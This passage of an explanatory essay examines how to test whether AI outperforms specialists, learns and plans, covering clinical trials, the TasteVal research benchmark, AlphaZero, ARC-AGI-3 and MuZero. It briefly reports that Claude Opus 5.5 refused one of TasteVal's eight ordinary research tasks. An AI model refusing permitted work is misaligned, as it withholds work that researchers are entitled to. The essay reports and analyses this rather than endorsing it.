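In several other studies, doctors worked under more normal conditions, and the AI's lead was smaller. The studies used different cases and models, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the tools.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 randomized trial in which 50 physicians, nearly half of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with conventional reference sources had a median score of 74%, and those who could also use a language model had 76%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional sources, a substantial lead, but far smaller than the 60 points or more in Microsoft's study.

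Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested the same doctors with different sets of tools. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and asked 101 US generalists to write treatment plans for six cases each. Every doctor did two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The doctors scored higher when they could use AI, but still below the leading models working alone.

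For each case in this study, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated the possible actions, and their ratings became the answer key. An AI could do no better than agree with them completely, so the study could not show that an AI outperforms specialists. It is good evidence only for how an AI compares with the typical generalist.

Both trials show that the human obsolescence test would be awkward to apply. In the 2024 trial, doctors who had the model scored well below the model alone. Wu and colleagues found something similar, but they also calculated that if the doctors had adopted every suggestion GPT-5.4 made to them, the combined plans would have been better than both the doctors' own plans and GPT-5.4's. Whether humans still added anything depends on whether one looks at what the doctors and the model produced together or at what they could have produced.

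The gap between AI and doctors has been smaller in tests that used real patients' records. Brodeur and colleagues (*Science*, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of 76 emergency patients. The model identified the correct diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. A comparison with two doctors is weak evidence about emergency physicians in general.

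*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE, a system that took medical histories from patients at a primary care clinic. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the primary care doctors, even though, unlike them, it worked only by text chat and couldn't see health records. That result is impressive, but it wouldn't meet a definition that requires a system to outperform specialists.

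### TasteVal and the best of 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a more demanding human standard in a different field, AI research. It measures how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret, but they published one task they had decided not to use. In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion taken from raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

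The researcher, whether human or AI, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) and reports the result. The coding agent is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether the researcher is a person or a model. The researcher reads the report and describes the next experiment. This continues until the researcher has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

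The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard for comparison. Efficiency is measured by the GPU time needed to reach the same score, so a model that needs 20 hours where the best expert needs 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure is partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and then converted the results into human units.

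Opus 5.5's lead is much smaller if one ignores speed. Given the full budget, its improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was 14% larger than the best expert's. The 14% is the relevant figure for someone who wants better research, and the 2.3 for someone who wants the same research from less computing time.

The best expert attempt on each task is a considerably lower standard than the best living expert. If n people are drawn at random from a pool, the best of them will on average be n/(n + 1) of the way up its ranking. The experts made 24 attempts on eight tasks, an average of three per task, which puts the best attempt at around the 75th percentile of the pool. Reaching the 90th would take nine attempts per task. However, the pool was a strong one, so its 75th percentile may be well above the middle of the profession. The model was also at a disadvantage, since its figure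 is an average over six runs per task while the experts' figure is their best attempt.

Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the refusal as missing data, and when they scored the experts on the same seven tasks, the result was almost unchanged, at 2.25. Leaving the task out is reasonable for measuring ability, but someone counting the fields in which AI outperforms specialists might include it, because a model that refuses a task hasn't outperformed anyone at it.

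The fixed coding agent helps isolate judgment, but the result doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 or the experts would be better at writing and debugging their own experiments, which is a large part of a researcher's job. To check whether splitting the work held the AI back, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 play both roles. Its efficiency was 0.80 times the experts' when it worked alone and 0.84 times when it worked through the coding agent, which is no real difference. They didn't run a similar check on the humans.

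Some signs suggest that the experts found the arrangement harder. An automated monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, mostly for leaving out necessary details, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no GPU time and became rarer as the experts got used to the format, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence of a handicap. Still, people used to working out the details in code may do worse when they have to describe everything in words.

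TasteVal also provides the problem and a reliable score after each experiment, whereas researchers at the frontier have to choose the problem and often have to invent the measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare under equal conditions, and with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the experts worked in teams, so the result doesn't reach the upper two rungs of the ladder.

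In this comparison, a 2026 AI model wrote all the human experts' code, though the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Experts limited to 2010 technology would not have had that help, which shows how much the human standard can change in 16 years.

### Checking a human comparison

A judge should find out how the testers recruited the experts and what incentive the experts had to try hard. Jaffe and Sherburn matched people to tasks in their own research areas and paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The doctors in Microsoft's study had no time limit but were told to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, though the journal selects these cases for their difficulty. Paying the doctors for correct answers would have made them stronger opponents.

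It also matters whether the experts took the same test. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) introduces a set of real emergency chest-pain cases and includes some physician scores, but the physicians read machine translations and each had a different set of patients. The paper therefore treats these scores as a reference point and describes a planned study in which AI systems and doctors from several hospitals will all work on the same cases.

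"Equal tools" can mean the same tools for both sides or the normal tools for each. Normal tools seem the better choice for a specialist-based definition, since specialists normally look things up. But normal tools now include AI. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that 66% of American physicians use language models. In the study of rare blood diseases, the gap between hematologists and other doctors disappeared once they had all seen a model's suggestions. If a judge allows such help, the system under test may be competing against doctors who are using a copy of it. Reporting separate results with and without AI, as Wu and colleagues did, at least makes clear which human standard the system has passed.

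Cost can also change the result of a comparison. An attempt at a TasteVal task cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including pay and GPU time. On an equal budget, the model would get about 32 attempts and keep its best result. In Microsoft's study, "cost" means the bill for doctor visits and medical tests. MAI-DxO's economical setting was more accurate than the doctors and cost less, at $2,396 per case compared with their $2,963. A more accurate setting, which scored 85.5%, cost $7,184 per case.

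A model may also have seen the answers during training. Most of Microsoft's 56 recent cases were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. Wu and colleagues kept some of their cases private and deliberately trained two models on the public ones. Those two models became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones, a pattern that none of the models in the main comparison showed. Brodeur and colleagues also compared older and newer cases and found no significant difference. But Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that only a prospective study, which follows new patients as they arrive, would avoid the problem.

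Even uncontaminated test scores may not predict performance on the job. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, where some clinicians had help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group, with no significant difference after adjustment. The trial tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show how the model would have done alone, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that outperforms clinicians on written cases would also improve patients' health.

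An average can hide serious failures. Jaffe and Sherburn report that a model's efficiency relative to the experts often differs by orders of magnitude from task to task, so a model could be 2.3 times as efficient overall and still be far less efficient on some tasks. In medicine, rare disasters may matter more than the average. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports encouraging results, with 20.7% of physicians' answers rated poor or very poor, against 4.7% for Anthropic's Opus model, which also had a much higher average. But the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested varied widely, with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Anyone judging whether a system outperforms specialists should therefore compare both sides' rates of serious errors, and shouldn't accept a higher average as proof if the system also makes more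 fatal mistakes.

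## Testing whether it learns

A system that beats specialists has shown skill, but the specialist-based definition also requires it to learn, and a system can have one without the other. A chess engine may play in exactly the same way after its thousandth win over a grandmaster as it did before its first. Whether that engine "can learn" depends on which of three things the word means:

- **Training before release.** The developer adjusts the system with examples or practice, then stops and ships the result.
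- **Adapting within a task.** The released system improves at a task while working on it, from examples, feedback or its own notes. It may lose the improvement when the task ends.
- **Lasting improvement.** The released system carries what it has learned from one job into later ones.

| System | Training before release | Adapting within a task | Lasting improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very little | No | No |
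| AlphaZero's finished chess player | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that saves notes and rereads them in later jobs | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through its notes |

A finished chess engine can therefore pass only if training before release is enough. But on that reading the requirement rules out very little, because developers train nearly all modern AI systems and only hand-written programs would fail. The reading also fits the wording badly, because "can learn" describes an ability the system still has, and a finished engine has only the results of earlier learning. It would be better to drop the learning requirement if the engine is meant to pass, or to require at least adaptation within a task if it is meant to fail.

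### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero shows how much a system can learn before release. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no examples of human play. Its core is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable settings. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The settings start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training then repeats a loop:

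1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, concentrating on moves that look good to the network and that it hasn't yet explored much.
2. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it explored each move. AlphaZero chooses its move using π.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
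4. The training program adjusts the network's settings to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
5. AlphaZero uses the adjusted network in its next games.

The training program makes these adjustments by reducing an error score:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term gets smaller as the network's move probabilities approach those from the search. The third keeps the settings, θ, from growing too large, and c sets the strength of this penalty.

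AlphaZero can improve without a teacher because its search looks ahead, so the move probabilities the search produces, π, are usually better than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to predict π without searching. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo after less than two. In the final 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. It beat Elmo 90 times, drew twice and lost eight times.

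Four hours is a short time, but AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of practice. By then it had completed 300,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 1.2 billion positions counting repeats. A person looking at one position per second would need 39 years without a break to see that many. AlphaZero took only four hours because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network.

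*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, which worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the finished chess player couldn't play shogi. A judge must therefore decide what counts as "the system". The finished chess player doesn't learn, while the training program, together with its thousands of chips, learns continually and can start on a new board game. The sensible choice is whatever the developer releases, since otherwise any product could pass because of what its laboratory can do.

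### Chollet's measure of learning

AlphaZero's billion positions show why skill alone says little about how well a system learns. The AI researcher François Chollet made this the basis of a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, and takes into account three things:

- **Priors:** the knowledge a system has before it starts on the task.
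- **Experience:** the amount of practice or data it gets.
- **Generalization difficulty:** how far the task differs from what its priors and experience have prepared it for.

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge of card games and learn to play a new one equally well, the first after 20 hands and the second after 20,000. An ordinary test would score them equally, but Chollet's measure would rate the first much higher. He argues that a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it barely generalizes.

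*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary that includes a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. The doubt seems reasonable, since a doctor who took 20 years to become the world's best diagnostician is not obviously less intelligent than a colleague who became fairly good in two. This objection matters less for a specialist-based definition, because it tests skill separately and needs Chollet's measure only for the learning requirement.

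### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

Chollet also devised the ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules, the goal and a way to reach it. *Schema* (2026) divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 "semi-private" ones that the organizers use to test models, and 55 that they keep for a competition.

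The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and later levels count for more. The penalty for exceeding the human baseline is quadratic, so an AI that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. Counting actions measures experience in Chollet's sense, because the player learns something about the game from every action.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the baseline tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who could attempt each game only once. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which can be a very small group. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, gives the example of taking the third-best of four or five people.

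ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. In the published results for the 25 public games, people completed a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In two of the games, only two people succeeded. Since the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, an AI that matches it on every level does considerably better than a typical member of the public.

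### How AI systems score

The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test launched. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

These scores depend heavily on what the model is allowed to remember. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for several leading models, and they are much lower:

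| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (setup not stated) |

The order of the models changes too, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead in the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra ahead with memory features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Adaptation within a task therefore depends on both the model and its memory, so a judge should test the combination that people will use.

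ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. The organizers found that once a frontier model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a human. They had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded.

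Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The results are strong evidence that the best models can adapt within an unfamiliar task at least as efficiently as ordinary people. They are weaker evidence about the rest of Chollet's definition, because an action count leaves out everything the model learned before the game began. A model may have trained on descriptions of thousands of video games, or practiced on games much like these. People bring a lifetime of experience too, and the designers tried to make the games depend only on basic knowledge that everyone has. Models can't memorize the test games, which are kept secret, but they can still practice on the public ones.

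Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were skeptical of ARC before this version existed, partly because publicity encourages developers to chase a high score for its own sake. The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months could reflect models that learn better, better preparation for this kind of game, or both. Most of the rise came from new models that developers trained and released during those months, not from a single model that kept learning.

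Success on one kind of learning task also doesn't guarantee success on another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 but 81.7% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles don't involve exploring an interactive game.

ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, since the games are small and have fixed rules and a definite end. The foundation plans to launch a successor in early 2027 that will test whether systems can invent new ideas. The games also have no specialists, which is a more important limitation for a definition based on outperforming them. A high score shows that a system can learn something new, but not that it can learn a specialist field such as radiology.

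### Improvement that lasts after release

ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, so it doesn't test whether a system that has played 50 games is better at the next one. The 2026 systems built for it do show two ways learning could last.

The first is to keep notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries short batches of actions and writes down the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts it might reuse. Its files remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to read at once. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's prize for best paper with a related method, in which the model can use code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

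If an operator kept such files after the game, the agent could consult them in its next job. It seems fair to count this as lasting learning if performance improves, since people also rely on notebooks. But besides storing notes, the agent has to find the right one at the right time and recognize when a note no longer applies.

The second way is to train a new version of the model on the old version's experience. Frieder recorded exactly what the agent produced and how probable each choice had been, so that developers could later train on successful behavior. On each track, one submission used a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Retraining changes the model itself, but the developer decides when to do it and what to include. Who starts the retraining will matter a great deal to someone worried about a machine escaping human control, but it may not matter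 to someone worried about jobs, because the product improves either way.

These systems show that notes can support a lot of learning within a task, but they don't show a released model getting steadily better at a job over several months, which is what lasting improvement would mean for most specialists.

A judge could test both kinds of learning directly. For the machine that reads chest X-rays, the test might go as follows:

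1. Choose a condition that was missing from the machine's training, and score the machine on images of it.
2. Show it 50 more cases, giving the correct answer after each, then score it on new images. An improvement shows adaptation within the task.
3. Return it to ordinary work for a month, then test it again on new images of the condition without any reminder. If it still does better than at the start, the improvement has lasted.
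4. Repeat its original test, in case learning about the new condition has made it worse at the old ones.

Radiologists unfamiliar with the condition should go through the same steps. If they need 50 cases and the machine needs 5,000 to reach the same accuracy, the machine can learn, but a hospital facing a new disease would be better off with the radiologists. A hospital may still prefer a machine that fails the third step, because a machine that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did when the hospital tested it.

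### The case for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further than Chollet and would make learning the central goal of AI research. They argue that humans are themselves specialists, and that a system with limited resources does better by specializing than by spreading its effort across everything. The best AI would therefore be one that can quickly become a specialist in whatever people need. They base their definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence on this reasoning.

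Their two ways of sorting definitions, by doing or learning and by scope, help show what is unusual about this one. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the broadest definition based on learning, calling an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. OpenAI's charter gives the narrowest definition based on doing, because it defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

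| | Anything | Anything important | Anything humans can do | Important things humans can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can do it already** | Legg and Hutter | None here | Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's charter |
| **Can learn it** | Yampolskiy | Goldfeder and colleagues | ARC Prize | Nilsson |

The claim that humans are specialists rests partly on the idea that evolution equipped them for tasks such as walking and recognizing objects. People find these tasks easy and chess hard, while for computers the reverse has often been true. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and that an ordinary computer can now play far better than he can.

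That example shows that people play chess less well than machines, but not that human learning is narrow. Generality is about how many different things someone can learn, so a person who could learn every profession would be remarkably general even if they were never the best at any of them.

The proposed measure, speed of learning, is also incomplete because it depends on hardware. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours but needed over a billion positions. With half as many chips, it would have taken longer to learn the same thing from the same experience. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic limits on resources but don't specify any. A judge should record both experience and clock time, since counting experience, as Chollet does, would compare learners more fairly, while clock time matters more to someone who needs a new skill soon.

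### The No Free Lunch theorem

Part of the argument for specialization is mathematical. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in their No Free Lunch theorem, published in 1997, that any two optimization algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. An algorithm that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

For example, a program might see the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the fourth. There are 16 such strings. Every three-digit opening has two possible endings, and the program can be right about only one of them, so it will get exactly eight of the 16 strings right whatever rule it follows.

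If only four of the strings ever occur (0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010), a program that continues the pattern gets all four right, and one that always breaks the pattern gets none. The average over all 16 strings was correct, but it was useless for choosing a program in this case.

Chollet makes the same objection to applying the theorem too widely, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. The theorem weights all problems equally, but the tasks that arise in our universe are a small and highly structured selection. Medicine, law and engineering all involve causes, objects and language, so a system that has learned about these in one field may already know something useful in another. The theorem therefore counts against a definition that requires success at anything at all, but has almost no bearing on whether one system could outperform specialists in every human profession.

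Strictly, the theorem still applies to an AI that chooses among many algorithms, because a program that does this is itself an algorithm. Yampolskiy suggests that such an AI could escape the theorem, but in the four-digit example, a program that switched between rules would still get eight out of 16. Having many methods is useful only because real problems contain clues about which one will work.

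### Specialists and general models

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, when the tasks compete for its capacity or require conflicting changes to its settings. They cite AlphaFold to show what a system can achieve by concentrating on one problem, and doubt that an AI trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match the best specialist at either.

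They accept that training on related tasks can help, as well as Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. AlphaZero fits both sides of their view. It used a general learning method to beat engines built on human chess knowledge, but each trained player specialized in a single game.

Recent results favor general models in some fields. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Faisal describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, another general model. Skill at writing code, following an argument and remembering the literature probably helps with mathematics, so breadth can be an advantage there.

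The ARC competition suggests that specialization looks very useful when computing power is scarce, but that a general model may win anyway when there is a great deal of it. Contestants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of them scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and Faisal gives the 2026 winner's score as 91.25%. GPT-6.2, without those limits, scored 95.8% on its own test of the same benchmark. To fit a large general model onto the permitted hardware, Frieder removed some of its internal components, stored the rest less precisely and trained it further. The resulting agent scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than many small general models have, though the comparison isn't clean because the game sets and setups differ.

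Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large general models specialize internally, since many of them send different pieces of text to different parts of the network. But if that counts as specialization, almost any successful general model becomes evidence for their view. If a single system outperforms both radiologists and tax lawyers, a judge can count it as outperforming specialists in both fields, however it divides the work internally.

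### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that the argument about human specialization confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as performing well across all computable environments. Hassabis and Musk make the weaker claim that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They conclude that brains are "extremely general".

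Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their intelligence feels general to them because they can't perceive the problems they can't solve.

Yampolskiy reproduces an example from LeCun about the optic nerve, which carries about a million fibers from each eye. LeCun is sure that if a surgeon cut the nerve and reconnected the fibers in a random order, even in infancy, the person would never learn to see as well as others do. The scrambled signal would contain the same information, but the brain's visual system relies on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the picture.

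This example shows a limit on the visual system more convincingly than a limit on people. Fibers from neighboring parts of a picture tend to be active together, so an engineer with recordings and a computer could work out the original order. Hassabis and Musk are right that people can extend their abilities a very long way with time and tools, but Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no individual has unlimited amounts of either. The two sides disagree mainly about which resources to hold fixed when they call something general. A specialist-based definition doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it compares machines with people only in fields where human specialists exist.

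### How broad adaptability has to be

Goldfeder and colleagues reject generality as a goal, but their own requirement is very broad. Their formal definition covers any task humans can do. Elsewhere they limit it to important tasks and leave others to define "important". Even the narrower wording covers every major profession.

The requirement is easier to meet than Good's because the system needn't have all the skills at once. For each field, some course of learning must enable the system to outperform people, but the course can differ from field to field. A system could learn radiology, forget it while learning tax law, and still qualify. AlphaZero's method worked this way on a small scale, training a separate player for each of chess, shogi and Go.

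Measuring how quickly a system learns also doesn't avoid the endless testing that Goldfeder and colleagues object to in definitions based on performance. A system that learns ten skills quickly might fail to learn the eleventh, so evaluators still need a varied sample of tasks, and each test takes longer because the system has to learn the task first. They also need a time limit, which the definition doesn't include, because otherwise a system that would need a thousand years to learn radiology could still count as able to learn it.

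## Testing whether it plans

A machine can learn a great deal and still act out of habit. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where it leads. Suppose the hospital also uses its X-ray reader to schedule follow-up scans. A machine that plans goes round a loop:

1. **Represent the situation.** It keeps a record of the patients, scanners, staff and deadlines.
2. **Predict.** It works out what would follow from several possible bookings, such as who would then have to wait until Thursday.
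3. **Compare.** It ranks the predicted results against the goal, such as scanning the most urgent patients first.
4. **Act.** It makes the first booking, or the first few.
5. **Revise.** It checks what happened, updates the record and starts again.

A simpler program that gave each patient the next free slot would skip the predicting and comparing. It might still produce good schedules in a quiet week, so good results alone don't prove that a system plans.

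### How MuZero searches

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, needed the rules of the game to look ahead, because its search had to know what position each move would lead to. Few jobs come with such a rulebook. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement. Their program, MuZero, learns to predict the consequences of its moves from experience, using three functions:

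- **Representation** turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- **Prediction** takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and an estimate of the outcome, much as AlphaZero's network does.

To choose a move, MuZero applies the dynamics function to an imagined action, then to another action from the resulting state, building a tree of possible futures. It ran 800 simulations before each move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Like AlphaZero, it favors the moves the search explored most. After making one real move, it searches again from the real board.

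MuZero's training requires its hidden state only to support accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and results, not to describe the board. A judge who required a readable map of the situation inside the system would wrongly fail MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best Atari program in 42 of 57 games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also measured how much the search contributed after training. It helped a lot in Go but much less in Atari, where the gains leveled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero even played the Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing moves without looking ahead. The researchers suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. A system can therefore need planning to learn a skill but little planning to perform it. When a tester can switch the search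 off, comparing performance with and without it is the most direct test of whether the system is planning now.

### Plans written in words

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, by a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Its plan is usually text.

| Part of the loop | MuZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Represent | A hidden state made of numbers | The request, notes and tool results, as text |
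| Predict | The dynamics function | Written reasoning, such as "this change should fix the error" |
| Compare | Estimated values for many continuations | Often only a few options, weighed in words |
| Act | One move | A command to a tool |
| Revise | A new search before every move | New reasoning and an edited task list |

A written task list is easy to read, but it is weak evidence of planning. A model's training data includes many to-do lists, so it can produce a plausible one for almost any job, whether or not the list then guides what it does. A tester can check by removing or reordering items partway through and seeing whether the model's actions change. A tester can also miss real planning, because a model may work out several steps ahead without writing them down.

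Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the MuZero approach. They argue that a world model, a learned model of how a situation changes, lets a system simulate and therefore plan, and they doubt that predicting text is the best way to achieve this. This is a reasonable argument for building world models, but it doesn't show that language-model agents can't plan. A model that predicts text well may have learned a good deal about how situations change.

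### Why a bounded field helps

In a bounded field, a planner usually starts with the rules and the goal. The hospital's scheduling machine has data on how long a scan takes and which patients are urgent, and it never has to consider buying another scanner. A machine asked to "improve the radiology department" would first have to decide what counts as an improvement and what it is allowed to change.

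Computer scientists have used STRIPS, a simple language for describing planning problems, to study how hard planning is. A STRIPS problem consists of facts that can be true or false, a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects. For example, scanning a patient might require that the patient has fasted and the scanner is free, and its effect would be that the patient has been scanned.

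*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is, in general, PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. No known method solves all of them quickly. Each additional fact doubles the number of possible situations, so 30 facts allow more than a billion and 100 allow about 10³⁰. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bylander's result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

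Solutions can also be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. With 64 disks and one move per second, it would take about 585 billion years. Yet a child can learn the rule for choosing the next move, so a long plan isn't necessarily difficult to work out.

Bylander's result concerns the worst case across every problem that STRIPS can express, including ones that arise only in mathematical proofs, so it is weak evidence of how hard an ordinary week's schedule is. A hospital also wants a good schedule, not proof that it is the best possible. The result applies equally to human planners, so it can't show that a machine won't outperform them. Bylander also identified restrictions that make planning tractable.

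Goldfeder and colleagues use the result to argue for specialization. An agent that limits the environments, goals and actions it has to handle can exploit the structure of its field and avoid the worst cases. This is a good reason to expect strong planning to appear first in bounded fields. But a general system given the same scheduling problem and rules can exploit the same structure. The result for very simple actions also shows that a field with few rules can still be hard.

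### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the errors of models that produce text piece by piece "diverge exponentially" as the text gets longer, which makes long tasks brittle. They take the argument from a 2024 lecture by LeCun, one of their number, which included the formula

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps. The table applies it to a system with a 1% error rate, and then to the same system if it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, which leaves a 0.1% rate.

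| Steps | Success with no errors caught | Success with 90% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Error correction greatly increases the chance of success at 500 steps, but that chance still falls exponentially with the number of steps. It drops to 50% after about 69 steps without error correction and about 693 with it.

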